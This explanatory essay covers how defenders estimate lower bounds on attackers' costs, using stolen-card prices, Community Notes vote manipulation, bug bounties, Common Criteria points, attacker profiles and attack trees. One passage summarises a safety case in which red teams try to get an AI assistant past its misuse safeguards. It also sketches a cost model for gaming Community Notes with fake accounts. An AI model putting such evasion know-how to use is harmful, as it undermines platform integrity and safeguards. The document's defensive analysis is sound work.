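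Even a correct retail price can be too high for someone who buys thousands of accounts, because large buyers may get discounts. The Cambridge researchers left one large vendor out of their index partly because it sold mainly to retail customers and charged more.

Piggybacking also had a wholesale market. In *FTC Shuts Down Credit Repair Using Tradelines, Piggybacking, and Identity Theft Reports*, Rhode quotes a complaint about a seller who bought a database of 220 willing cardholders for $152,500. The cardholders had 524 credit accounts between them, so the seller paid about $291 per account. The cardholders also charged a fee for each person they added, but the seller could spread the $291 over several customers.

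A thief who uses a stolen card may give up the chance to sell it. If a dealer would have paid $6 for the card and won't take it after it has been used, using it costs the thief $6, even though the thief paid nothing for it. Economists call this an opportunity cost. It is usually lower than the card's retail price, since the dealer also wants a profit, and it falls to zero if the thief has more cards than anyone wants to buy.

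### Spreading a cost over many attacks

Some costs are fixed, meaning that the attacker pays them once however many attacks follow. Others arise again with each attack. If the fixed cost is F, the cost per attack is v and the attacker makes N attacks, the average cost of an attack is

F/N + v

As N grows, the first term shrinks toward zero, so if the number of attacks has no limit, v is the only lower bound on the average that always holds.

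*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example of both kinds of cost, using Community Notes, a system on X in which users add corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. An attacker can get around this by running several accounts, building rating histories that make them look politically diverse, and then having them all rate the same note as helpful.

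The researchers, several of whom work on Community Notes, estimate the cost of promoting one note as

C = c_m + n_v · n_a · c_a + n_v · c_v

Here, c_m is the cost of training a model to predict how the system will score notes. The attack needs n_v votes, with n_a accounts for each vote. Each account costs c_a and each vote costs c_v.

Training the model costs almost nothing, because X publishes the ratings and the code, and a free allowance from a commercial provider covers most of the computing. An account costs $3 a month for a prepaid phone plan. A vote costs about $0.05, which is ten seconds of work at California's minimum wage. Ten votes from ten accounts therefore cost

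$0 + (10 × 1 × $3) + (10 × $0.05) = $30.50

The $30.50 would be a poor lower bound, because the attacker can use the same accounts to support more than one note. If the attacker does this within the month, the $30 for phone plans is a fixed cost, and each additional note adds only the cost of its votes.

| Notes promoted | Phone plans per note | Votes per note | Total per note |
|---|---|---|---|
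| 1 | $30.00 | $0.50 | $30.50 |
| 10 | $3.00 | $0.50 | $3.50 |
| 100 | $0.30 | $0.50 | $0.80 |

Even the $0.50 may be too high, since an attacker could automate the voting or hire people in a country with lower wages. The attacker may also need fewer than ten votes. Selvam and colleagues estimated the number by repeatedly adding whichever single vote helped most, and acknowledge that a full search might find a smaller set.

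The estimate also leaves out some costs. It includes only one month of phone service, but accounts must be at least six months old before they can rate notes. Six months of service for ten accounts would cost $180. The estimate also excludes the ratings that make the accounts look diverse. In the simulation, each account first rated 100 other notes. At $0.05 a rating, doing this by hand for ten accounts would cost $50, which is more than the entire $30.50 estimate.

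Leaving out costs is safe for a lower bound, but some of the costs the model includes are too high for one. An attacker might add the phone number only when the account is old enough, and might use software to do the ratings. Nobody has shown that the omitted costs outweigh these overestimates, so the total can't be treated as a lower bound. Selvam and colleagues intended the model to show which costs matter most, and it does that well. Phone plans account for almost all of the cost of a single attack.

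A defender can also raise the attacker's costs. If X counted votes on each note only from a random 1% of users, the attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, and the cost of promoting one note would rise to about $3,000. X has since introduced a related safeguard that recalculates scores using only ratings it requested. Other safeguards look for groups of accounts that often vote together. This makes accounts harder to reuse, which limits how many notes an attacker can spread the fixed cost over.

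The same reasoning applies to the $20 card. A thief who uses it for one payment spends $20 on that payment, but a thief who uses it for five spends $4 on each. If the bank blocks every card after three fraudulent payments, it can divide the $20 by three and conclude that the thief spends an average of at least about $6.67 per payment. Without such a limit, the price of a card provides no lower bound on the average cost of a payment.

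### Rewards that nobody claims

A company can estimate an attacker's costs by offering money to anyone who breaks its product and seeing whether anyone does, instead of adding up prices. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed using such rewards to measure a system's "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a weakness in it.

If someone claims a $1,000 reward, the cost to break is at most $1,000, since a criminal could have bought the same information for that price. If nobody claims it, Schechter argues that the cost is at least $1,000, because anyone who could find a weakness for less would have made a profit by reporting it. The company offering the reward has to pay for every new weakness and fix each one until the reports stop. His example is RSA, an encryption company that offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could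 break its keys.

An unclaimed reward is the only one of these sources that directly supports a lower bound on the attacker's cost. It also covers the whole attack, including methods the company never thought of, whereas a price list covers only the steps listed on it. But the reward supports that bound only if people who can break the system would rather claim it than use their ability in any other way.

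Criminals may not claim a reward for reporting a weakness, even when the reward exceeds what the weakness cost them to find. If a weakness costs $600 to find and a criminal group will pay $5,000 for it, the finder may ignore a $1,000 reward for reporting it. Someone who relies on stolen cards may not want to explain the method to a bank. The attackers with the lowest costs may therefore be the least likely to come forward.

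Honest testers may stay away too. Suppose two people could each find the weakness for $600, but only the first to report it gets the $1,000 reward. If each has an even chance of being first, the expected reward is $500, so neither has a financial reason to start, and the reward goes unclaimed even though the cost to break is only $600. Ozment argued that Schechter's market is best understood as an auction, used auction theory to improve its design, and described some fundamental problems with the idea.

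Fixed costs are a problem here too. Schechter suggests that a system that costs at least $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief, but he adds in a footnote that this holds only if the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. At ten thefts, the average cost per theft is $100, the same amount that each theft brings in.

A bank could apply the idea by paying testers to get a flagged payment past its detector. If many skilled testers tried for months and failed, that would be some evidence that the attack is expensive for people like them. It would be much weaker evidence that the attack is expensive for a thief who has many stolen cards.

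### Turning a price into a lower bound

A defender can make a market price much safer to use by subtracting any part of it that some attackers could avoid paying. The bank could do this for the card as follows. All figures after the initial $20 are invented.

1. **Define what the attacker needs.** The thief needs any card that changes the card-type field and can make the payment. It doesn't have to come from the marketplace that the bank looked at.
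2. **Find the cheapest way to get it.** The bank checks other vendors, countries and products, and uses the lowest price instead of the average. Suppose it finds a suitable card for $14.
3. **Allow for suppliers and thieves.** If dealers pay $6 for a stolen card, the bank lowers its figure to $6. If it has reason to think that thieves have many cards they can't sell, it uses zero.
4. **Divide by the number of attacks.** If the bank reliably blocks a card after three payments, the cost is $2 per payment. With no limit, it is zero.
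5. **Remove avoidable extras.** The bank doesn't add anything for failed purchases, equipment the thief may already own, or time and skill that it can't yet price.
6. **Leave room for error.** The bank may have missed a cheaper dealer, and prices may fall. It rounds down to $1 and records the date and its assumptions.

The last step is a matter of judgment, because a survey of prices can't prove the figure, whatever the safety margin. But the bank can state the two claims its $1 figure depends on. The first is that every card costs the thief at least $3, including the money the thief could have made by selling it, and the second is that no card makes more than three payments. Other people can check both claims, which they couldn't do with a bare estimate of $20.

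For a thief who is happy with any profit, lowering the price from $20 to $1 matters only for payments of up to about $20. On larger payments, the original prices didn't rule out any changes either. To make fraud unprofitable on a $200 payment, the bank would have to make the attack more expensive, and better research into card prices wouldn't help.

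## How can effort, skill and access be estimated when they have no market price?

The bank's $1 lower bound for a stolen card left out the thief's time and skill, because the bank can't look up a price for either. The figure is still a valid lower bound without them, but they may be most of the fraud's cost. A defender can instead rate an attack's difficulty with points, compare what the attack requires with what a given kind of attacker has, or pay people to attempt it and record how long they take. None of these methods produces a dollar figure by itself.

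### Rating an attack with points

Laboratories that certify the security of computer products use a points method to measure "attack potential", the effort that an attack requires. The method comes from *CEM:2022* (2022), the manual of Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. An evaluator scores the attack on five factors and adds up the points.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, up to a week 1, up to two weeks 2, up to a month 4, then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two, three, four, five and six months, and 19 for longer |
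| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialized 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time includes the time it takes to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out. Knowledge is restricted if a company shares it with partners under a confidentiality agreement, and critical if only a few individuals have it. The window of opportunity depends on how long the attacker needs access to the target and how many copies of it the attack uses up. If the attacker can't get enough access, the evaluator treats the attack as impossible.

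A total of 0–9 points is rated Basic, 10–13 Enhanced-Basic, 14–19 Moderate, 20–24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. If a developer claims that a product resists attackers with Moderate potential, the product fails when the evaluator finds a working attack that scores 19 or less.

Common Criteria works through an example in which an attacker guesses the code that unlocks a computer terminal. The code has four to six digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 3456.

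1. In the worst case, the user chooses only four digits. That leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 codes.
2. Removing the 14 rising and falling runs leaves 5,026.
3. The terminal locks after six wrong guesses, but the count resets every five minutes. An attacker who makes five guesses every five minutes can therefore make 60 an hour without locking it.
4. On average, the attacker finds the code after 2,513 guesses, which take just under 42 hours.
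5. This scores 1 point for time. A layman can do it with public information and standard equipment, so the total is 1.

Even in this simple case, evaluators could reasonably disagree about the score. The total of 1 assumes unlimited access, but the example describes access as "easy", which adds a point, making the total 2. Easy access is also supposed to mean less than a day, so if the attacker has to spend 42 hours at the terminal, access is moderate and the total is 5. A total of 1 is too low to rate according to the example, but anything from 0 to 9 is Basic in the manual's own table.

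The 42 hours are also an average, so an attacker may need less time. In 24 hours, an attacker can try 1,440 codes, which gives a 29% chance of finding the right one.

The same method can rate an attack on the bank's fraud detector. Suppose a thief who is proficient in machine learning takes three weeks to work out which changes to a payment get it past the detector. The thief uses a document that the bank shares only with its partners, and needs a few hours of access to the live system. The attack scores 4 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 11 points, or Enhanced-Basic. If the thief then gives away a program that carries out the attack, a layman could repeat it in an afternoon, for a score of 1 point. The original score of 11 would be far too high for anyone who has the program.

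Points can't be converted into money, because attacks with equal scores can cost very different amounts. If a layman needs six months and nothing else, the attack scores 17. If an expert needs one day and critical information, the attack also scores 17 (0 for the time, 6 for the expertise and 11 for the information). But an expert employee who already has the information would spend only a day's work on the second attack.

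Common Criteria describes the point values as "not mathematically proven" and allows evaluators to adjust them for different technologies. In *CEM:2022*, the scheme's manual (Common Criteria, *Publications*), the annex containing the points is guidance. The international standards body ISO (2026) published a new edition of the methodology in May 2026, and the annex on vulnerability assessment is binding in the final draft (ISO, 2025). Making the annex binding gives the method more authority, but it isn't evidence that the scores match what attackers spend.

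### Separating the attack from the attacker

Lenin deals with the case of the expert employee by describing the attack and the attacker separately. In his example of the problem this avoids, an analyst estimates that a lone criminal's attack has a 20% chance of success. The company then fixes some weaknesses and trains its staff, and a national security agency replaces the criminal as the likely attacker. The analyst can't tell how to update the 20%, because it combines facts about the company with facts about the criminal.

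In Lenin's method, an attack profile lists what the attack requires: its cost c, its difficulty d and the minimum time a. An attacker profile lists what the attacker has: a budget b, a skill level s and the available time t. The attacker can carry out the attack only if

c ≤ b, d ≤ s and a ≤ t

In one example, an attacker wants to steal secret data and has €100, a high level of skill and several days. One possible step, exploiting a software vulnerability, costs €200 and is very difficult, so the analyst removes it and studies the remaining steps. When the company fixes a weakness, the analyst changes only the profiles of the attack steps. The attacker profiles stay the same and can also be used for other companies.

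This method can cause false assurance if the analyst removes a step that the attacker could still manage. Lenin points out that an unskilled attacker might succeed by luck, and that a less skilled attacker with more time may do as well as a better one in a hurry. He therefore suggests a smoother rule from item response theory, which relates a person's ability and a task's difficulty to the chance of success. If β is the attacker's skill and δ the difficulty, the chance is

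p = e^(β−δ) / (1 + e^(β−δ))

Under the formula, an attacker succeeds half the time when skill equals difficulty. When difficulty is two units higher than skill, the chance of success falls to about 12%. It keeps falling as difficulty rises further but never reaches zero. Experts would have to agree on the numbers for skill and difficulty, and Lenin leaves the effect of time to later research.

The simple cut-off gives a safe lower bound only if the profile describes the most capable attacker the defender wants to cover. If the bank sets the skill level at a typical thief's, about half of all thieves may be able to do things the bank has ruled out.

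### Classes of attackers and their budgets

Defenders often describe attackers by class, each with a spending limit. *Security Without Detection* (Singh, Roy and Pushkala, 2025), a proposal for protecting small internet-connected devices, uses four classes.

| Class | Budget | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Script kiddie (a beginner who uses other people's tools) | $50 | 1 processor |
| Hobbyist | $500 | 8 processors |
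| Cybercriminal | $2,000 | 4 graphics processors |
| Organized crime | $10,000 | A network of 100 hijacked computers |

The spending limit for a class of attackers gives the defender an upper bound on the budget of anyone in that class. If hobbyists can spend at most $500, a bank that wants to stop them can set the budget ε to $500 without knowing what any particular hobbyist has. To be safe, it should use the limit rather than the typical amount. The guarantee covers only hobbyists, so the bank needs some other reason to believe that no thief with $600 will come.

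The limits also depend on what the attackers want. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. That limit is 600 times the script kiddie's budget, although both are beginners. The paper's novices are individuals who want to cause large-scale harm and might spend their life savings on it. A bank that estimated an attacker's budget from a study of another crime could easily be wrong by a similar factor.

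A cash limit doesn't include equipment that the attacker already controls. If the bank's cost function includes computing at rental prices, a gang with $10,000 and 100 hijacked computers can do more than the bank estimates. The bank can either price computing at zero or add the rental value of the computers to the gang's budget.

### Time, money and risk

In his Lancaster University doctoral thesis, *Anticipating Adversary Cost*, Derbyshire (2022) looked for a way to estimate these costs that companies could use in ordinary risk assessments. He began by interviewing industry practitioners. Their answers confirmed his finding from the literature that assessors have reliable data about their own weaknesses and the damage an attack would do, but often speculate about the attackers.

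One researcher observed and interviewed professionals whose job is to attack systems, using a practical attack scenario. He concluded that attackers consider three kinds of cost: time, money and risk.

Derbyshire's framework divides an attack into tactics, such as getting into a network and moving through it. For each tactic, the assessor notes which defenses are in place, lists the actions and knowledge the attacker would need, and estimates ranges for the hours and money required. The assessor then adjusts both ranges for duplicated work and risk. The result is one estimate in hours and another in pounds for the whole attack.

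To evaluate the framework, Derbyshire asked practitioners who carry out risk assessments whether it was valid and useful. Interviews are a good way to find out whether people could use the method and whether its results seem sensible to them, but checking how close the estimates come to what attackers actually spend would require records of the hours and money that went into real attacks.

### What is an hour worth?

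Keeping hours and money apart avoids having to choose a wage for the attacker, but a defender who wants to compare the cost with a gain in dollars has to choose one. If an attack takes m dollars and h hours, and the attacker values an hour at w dollars, the total cost is

c = m + w × h

Singh and colleagues need such a wage because their defense works mostly by wasting the attacker's time. Every request to a protected device has to come with the solution to a small computing puzzle. The system also adds fake targets and delays. In their main example, an attacker makes 10,000 attempts and the fake targets add 30%, for a total of 13,000. Each puzzle takes about 524,288 calculations (called hashes) at $4.7 × 10⁻¹¹ each, and each attempt involves a delay of eight seconds. The attacker's time is worth $50 an hour. Their formula, without a further multiplier for padded data that they also leave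 out of this example, gives:

- Computing: 13,000 × 524,288 × $4.7 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ $0.32
- Time: 13,000 × 8 seconds ≈ 28.9 hours, which at $50 an hour is about $1,444

Singh and colleagues report $3.20 for computing and $144 for time. Each figure is wrong by a factor of ten, one too high and the other too low. They also report that the total ranges from $1.10 to $312 when the price of a hash varies between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁰ dollars. By their formula, that variation moves the computing cost only from about $0.007 to $0.68, which can't explain a range of more than $300. The $1.10 matches a scenario in which they also cut the attacker's wage from $50 to $5.

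Once the arithmetic is corrected, almost the entire cost comes from the wage.

| Value of an hour | Total cost of the attack |
|---|---|
| $50 | $1,445 |
| $25 | $723 |
| $5 | $145 |
| $1 | $29 |
| $0 | $0.32 |

The $50 is based on what criminals charge for cybercrime services. It may be a fair value for someone who could sell the same hour to another customer, but a teenager with a free weekend has no such customer and may enjoy the work.

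The attacker spends the 28.9 hours waiting for a program to run, so that time may cost nothing even if the attacker's working time is expensive. A defender who wants a lower bound should count only the hours that need a person's attention. Here that leaves little more than the $0.32, and less if the attacker uses hijacked computers.

The claims about who is deterred have the same weakness. According to Singh and colleagues, a script kiddie with $50 gives up once the puzzles reach a difficulty of 14. But solving all 13,000 puzzles at that difficulty costs about half a cent, so if the script kiddie does give up, it must be because of the waiting.

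Instead of guessing a wage, the defender can calculate the wage at which the attack stops being worthwhile:

w\* = (g − τ − m) / h

If a thief needs $0.30 and four hours of work to get a $200 payment through, and will accept any profit, w\* is about $50 an hour. Anyone who values their time at less than that will attack. If the same four hours are enough for ten such payments, w\* rises to about $499. A bank can't rule out thieves who value their time at less than $50 an hour, but it can be fairly sure that many value it at less than $499, so it should expect the attack in the second case.

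### Measuring effort directly

Clymer and colleagues avoid having to put a wage on an attacker's time by comparing the hours an attack takes with the hours people are willing to spend on it. Their paper gives an example safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. In the example, a hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm, and wants to show that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

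The developer first hires a red team, people paid to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many each tester gets the assistant to fulfill and how long it takes. The safeguards include banning suspicious accounts, but bans would keep interrupting the test. A separate team therefore measures how long a delay each ban causes, and the developer adds that time to the results.

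Experts then estimate how many people try to cause the harm each year (a), how much damage a success would do (D), and how long people would keep trying. The expected damage per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how that time varies among the people who try. The integral is the average chance of success per attempt. The developer calculates R with the protected assistant and with no assistant at all, and the difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

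The safeguards change p(t). If a novice makes Q requests a day, r requests would take r/Q days with an unprotected assistant. With safeguards, they take r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the extra time estimated from the red team's results. The novice reaches the same chance of success later, and some novices will have given up by then.

Suppose, for example, that a novice with an unprotected assistant has no chance of success before day 30 and a 10% chance from then on, and that safeguards delay this by 60 days, to day 90. If 20% of those who try would continue for 30 days and 2% for 90, the safeguards cut the average chance of success from 2% to 0.2%. If 10% would continue for 90 days, they cut it only to 1%. The red team's measurements are the same in both cases, and only the experts' opinion about how persistent people are differs. That opinion matters as much here as the wage did for Singh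 and colleagues.

When a tester succeeds in 20 hours, the developer learns that the task takes someone like that tester at most 20 hours. The developer can treat 20 hours as a lower bound for novices only if it knows that no novice would be faster. Clymer and colleagues require testers to be more competent on average than novices, to have at least the same resources and information, and to be paid well for success. This may be enough to estimate average harm, although a few unusually fast novices could account for much of the risk. A guarantee that covered every novice would need a stronger comparison.

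A method that one person finds can also spread to others, as the thief's program did. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing after release and fix serious problems within a month. When they simulated the safeguards suddenly failing, using example figures, the risk took three months to cross the acceptable level, so a month was soon enough. A month would be too long for a kind of harm that someone could cause within days.

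The paper describes its calculation as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". It clearly explains how measured effort could support a claim about deterrence, but the developer in it is imaginary, so the paper isn't evidence that any real safeguards deter anyone.

### How far to trust the experts

All these methods depend on expert judgment. In the safety case, Clymer and colleagues cite expert assessment as evidence seven times, including for the claim that the other estimates are conservative. Testing can replace some of this judgment, but testers can't break the law as a criminal would, so experts still have to adjust for that.

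Experts will often disagree. Suppose a bank asks five of them how many hours a thief would need to find a way past its detector, and they answer 3, 8, 10, 12 and 40. The average (14.6 hours) or the median (10) might be a good estimate, but for a lower bound the bank should start with the 3 and ask that expert how the thief would do it. If the expert describes a method that works, the bank should keep the 3. If the method fails when the bank tries it, and the expert has no other, the bank can move up to 8. It shouldn't drop the 3 just because it is far from the rest, because the expert who knows the best attack will give the lowest figure.

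Asking more people helps only if they make different mistakes. If each of five people had an independent 50% chance of giving a figure that is too high, the chance that all five did would be about 3%. But people who use the same tools and read the same reports tend to overlook the same attacks, and if all five made the same mistakes, the chance would still be 50%.

The true figure can also fall below an expert's range. Suppose an expert who judges their own uncertainty correctly is 90% sure that an attack takes between 5 and 50 hours, and thinks a shorter time is as likely as a longer one. There is then a 5% chance that the attack takes less than 5 hours. An overconfident expert gives ranges that are too narrow, so the true figure falls below them more often. A bank could check for overconfidence by asking its experts to predict how long a red team will take, then comparing the predictions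 with the results. An expert whose 90% ranges contained the answer in only 10 of 20 tests would need to give wider ones.

Always choosing the lowest figure can make an evaluation too conservative. Clymer and colleagues warn that such evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. But a bank that raises its estimate to avoid false alarms no longer has a lower bound. If its experts can't rule out that some thief already has a program that beats the detector, the lowest credible figure is zero hours, which gives a labor cost of zero at any wage.

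## How do the costs of separate steps add up to a bound on a whole attack?

Most attacks take several steps, and the attacker can often choose between several ways of doing each part. A bank may have a lower bound on the cost of every step, even if some are zero, but it still has to combine them into a lower bound on the cost of the cheapest complete attack. The obvious way of combining them can give a figure that is too high.

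### The simplest rule

An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the basic steps at the bottom. In between, an AND means the attacker needs every branch below it, and an OR means any one branch is enough. In *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, Buldas, Laud and colleagues drew such a tree for a software company whose competitor wants to beat it to market. The competitor has to steal the unfinished code AND turn it into a product. To steal the code, it can bribe a programmer, hack the network OR hire a robber.

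To find the cheapest attack, an analyst works up from the bottom of the attack tree, keeping the cost of the cheapest branch at each OR and adding the costs of all the branches at each AND. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) proves that this method finds the minimum cost if each step appears in only one place in the tree. The method's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the tree. If some of the prices are too low, the total may be too low but not too high, so it is still a safe lower bound on the attacker's cost.

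### When one step does two jobs

Suppose a thief wants to send money from a victim's account. The thief has to log in and then enter a code that the bank texts to the victim's phone. There are three things the thief can buy, at invented prices:

- A: the victim's password, for $3
- B: spyware on the victim's phone, which reveals both the password and the code, for $8
- C: control of the victim's phone number, which reveals the code, for $12

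The thief needs (A or B) and (B or C), so the simple rule gives

min(3, 8) + min(8, 12) = 3 + 8 = $11

But the spyware does both jobs, so the thief can get the money for $8. Under the rule, the bank adds the price of the password for the login to the price of the spyware for the code, although anyone with the spyware doesn't need to buy the password. If the account holds $10, the bank will conclude that the attack loses $1, when it actually makes $2. The bank gets false assurance even though every price is correct.

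Whether the rule is wrong depends on whether the attacker can use a step twice. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) gives the example of an intruder who has to pass a turnstile and then a locked door. The intruder can get past either one with a forged badge, which costs $100. The intruder could also distract the guard at the turnstile for $30 and follow an employee through the door for $80. The simple rule gives $110, which is correct if the turnstile and the door each need their own badge. If one badge opens both, the answer is $100. A defender who doesn't know which is true should assume that one badge is enough, because that gives the lower figure.

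### Dividing the price of a shared step

Lenin repairs the rule by dividing the price of a shared step by the number of places where it appears. The spyware appears twice, so it counts as $4 in each place:

min(3, 4) + min(4, 12) = 3 + 4 = $7

This is below the true cost of $8, so it is a valid lower bound. The method works because it never counts an attack as more expensive than it is. It counts the full $8 for a thief who uses the spyware for both jobs, and only $4 for one who uses it for a single job.

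The bound can be much too low if a step appears in many places. If no step appears more than N times, the bound is at least 1/N of the true cost, so a step that appears 100 times could reduce the bound to 1/100 of the true cost.

The shares don't have to be equal. Lenin's proof requires only that they add up to the original price, so the bank could count the spyware as $3 for the login and $5 for the code:

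min(3, 3) + min(5, 12) = 3 + 5 = $8

That happens to be exactly right. Every such split gives a valid lower bound, so the bank can try several and keep the highest.

The prices of some shared steps don't need to be divided. If the thief needed (A and B) or (B and C), the simple rule would correctly give $11, because the thief takes only one of the two routes and pays for B once. Halving the price of B would needlessly lower the answer to $7. Lenin illustrates the method with a tree of this shape and describes the result as exact, but it is only a lower bound. A step's price only needs to be divided by the largest number of times that a single attack would count it.

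The bank can also get the exact answer by considering two cases. If the thief buys the spyware, they need nothing else and the total is $8. If not, the thief needs A and C, for $15. The answer is the cheaper total, $8. But each additional shared step doubles the number of cases, so ten shared steps mean 1,024 cases and thirty mean more than a billion.

### Why exact answers are hard

That doubling is hard to avoid. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that finding the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared steps is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Lenin proves a similar result by showing that attack trees can represent a well-known hard problem.

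Suppose a spy wants to watch every corridor in a building, and can watch a corridor from the room at either end. In the attack tree, each corridor is an OR between two rooms, and an AND joins all the corridors. If each camera costs $1, the cheapest attack puts cameras in the smallest set of rooms that covers every corridor. Finding that set is the vertex cover problem, so a fast, exact method for finding the cheapest attack in any attack tree would also solve every case of vertex cover quickly.

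Real trees are often easier to analyze than the worst case. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues convert the tree into a binary decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that branches on one step at a time, according to whether the attacker takes it. Their program then visits each box once. The flowchart can be enormous, but in practice it is usually compact, and the program can deal separately with any part of the tree that shares no steps with the rest.

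A defender needs these slower methods only when the quick lower bound is too low to settle whether the attack pays.

Skill requirements are easier to combine than monetary costs. An attack needs only as much skill as its hardest step, so at an AND node the analyst takes the maximum instead of the sum. Counting the same step twice doesn't change a maximum, so the simple rule gives the right minimum skill even when branches share steps, as Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove.

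### Attackers who can fail

So far, every step has worked. When steps can fail, the cost of an attack also depends on what the attacker does after a failure. Lenin traces a line of models that gave attackers more and more freedom. The table applies these models to an invented attack with a $100 prize and two required steps, each of which costs $10 per attempt and works 30% of the time. It leaves out the penalties for getting caught, which most of these models include.

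| Model | What the attacker can do | Average profit from attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-parameter | Choose one branch at each OR and try each step once | −$11 |
| Parallel | Choose any set of steps and launch them all at once | −$11 |
| Serial | Take the steps one at a time in a planned order, skipping any that no longer matter | −$4 |
| Fully adaptive | Choose each step after seeing how the last one went, but try each only once | −$4 |
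| Failure-free | Repeat failed steps without limit | +$33 |

An attacker who pays for both steps in advance spends $20 for a 9% chance of gaining $100, and loses $11 on average. If the attacker instead waits to see whether the first step works, they pay for the second only 30% of the time, so the average cost falls to $13 and the average loss to $4.

Retries change the result completely. If E is the average cost of repeating a step until it works, the attacker pays $10 for the first attempt and, 70% of the time, is back at the start:

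E = 10 + 0.7E, so E = 10/0.3 ≈ $33.33

A step that costs C per attempt and succeeds with probability p costs C/p on average if the attacker retries until it succeeds. The two steps together cost $66.67 on average, leaving an average profit of $33.33. The first four models all predict that nobody would attempt this attack. If real attackers can try again, that prediction gives false assurance (Lenin calls it a "false-positive result").

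Buldas and colleagues introduced the multi-parameter model, which was an advance because it combined costs, gains and probabilities in a single decision. But it assumed that branches share no steps, and redrawing the tree in a logically equivalent form could change the answer. The parallel model fixed both problems by examining every set of steps that could achieve the goal. Its creators considered it practical only for trees with up to about 30 basic steps because it took so much computing. The serial model also has to consider the order of the steps, and ten steps can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways.

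Researchers tried a genetic algorithm on larger trees. It starts with random sets of steps that would achieve the goal, then combines and alters them, keeping the most profitable ones. It could handle more than 100 steps, but it may miss the most profitable attack. If the best attack it finds loses $5, another might still make $20. Any error therefore underestimates the attacker's maximum profit, which is unsafe for a defender relying on the estimate.

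Lenin still uses genetic algorithms alongside upper bounds. If the algorithm finds an attack that makes $20 and an upper bound shows that none can make more than $25, the defender knows that the most profitable attack makes between $20 and $25.

### Why impossible powers help

*Upper Bounds for Adversaries' Utility in Attack Trees* (Buldas and Stepanenko, 2012) introduced the fully adaptive and failure-free models. In the failure-free model, attackers can repeat failed steps forever but must stop if they are caught. Lenin's improved version lets them continue even after being caught. Assuming an attacker who has endless time and money and can ignore the police makes the analysis safer and easier, though no real attacker is like this.

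It is safer for the same reason a low cost estimate is. The imaginary attacker can do everything a real one can, including giving up after a failure.

It is easier because a failure no longer changes anything except the money already spent. The tree is the same and the budget is still unlimited, so a step that was the best choice before it failed is still the best choice afterward, and the attacker might as well repeat it until it works. The attacker therefore doesn't need to plan for different combinations of successes and failures, or to choose an order. The attacker picks a set of steps and pays an average of C/p for each, which turns the game back into an attack tree with fixed prices.

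However, those prices are averages. A lucky attacker could complete each step on the first attempt and spend $20 in total, rather than the average $66.67. Lenin's method is for judging whether attacking is worthwhile on average. A bank that wants a lower bound on the cost of any single attack should count only one attempt at each step.

The analysis can stay practical under some realistic limits on the attacker. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) covers attackers who choose each step after seeing the last result and who are locked out of a step after a fixed number of failures. The attacker's reward shrinks as time passes. If the diagram consists only of parts joined end to end or side by side, a program can compute a score for each available step in a reasonable time, even for large diagrams, and the attacker does best by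 always trying the step with the highest score.

When steps can fail permanently, redrawing a shared step as several separate ones still causes errors, even if the steps that share it are alternatives. In an example from Tan and colleagues, an attacker can take a slow route that always works, or break through a control that leads to 20 quick options. Each option has a 10% chance of working and can be tried only once. If an analyst draws a separate copy of the control for each option, the slow route looks best, with a value of 0.0821 to the attacker, but the best strategy is actually worth 0.1769. The copies make it appear that the attacker must break through the control again after each failed option, when the attacker is already past it.

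### Working up the tree

With unlimited retries, an analyst can work up the tree using either profits or expenses. Buldas and Stepanenko used profits. Let U₁, U₂ and so on be the best profits from each branch if completing that branch alone won the whole prize. Lenin's improved rules are

- OR: U = max(U₁, U₂, …)
- AND: U ≤ min(U₁, U₂, …)

Buldas and Stepanenko added up the profits of the alternatives at an OR. With alternatives worth $30 and $20, they got a bound of $50, whereas Lenin's is $30. The AND rule holds because completing every step can't be more profitable than completing just one for the same prize.

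Lenin's other method uses expenses, which gives a tighter result. If E₁, E₂ and so on are the average costs of completing each branch, then

- OR: E = min(E₁, E₂, …)
- AND: E = E₁ + E₂ + …, if the branches share no steps

At the top of the tree, the analyst subtracts the total expenses from the prize. For the attack in the table, this gives the exact profit of $33.33. The profit rules give only an upper bound of $66.67, because they in effect subtract only the cost of the most expensive branch of an AND. If the attack needed a third step of the same kind, the expenses would come to $100 and the attack would no longer pay. The profit rules would still give $66.67, which would be a false alarm.

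When branches share steps, adding their costs can overstate the minimum cost of the attack, but the cost of the most expensive branch is still a valid lower bound. In the spyware example, logging in costs at least $3 and getting the code costs at least $8, so the whole attack costs at least $8.

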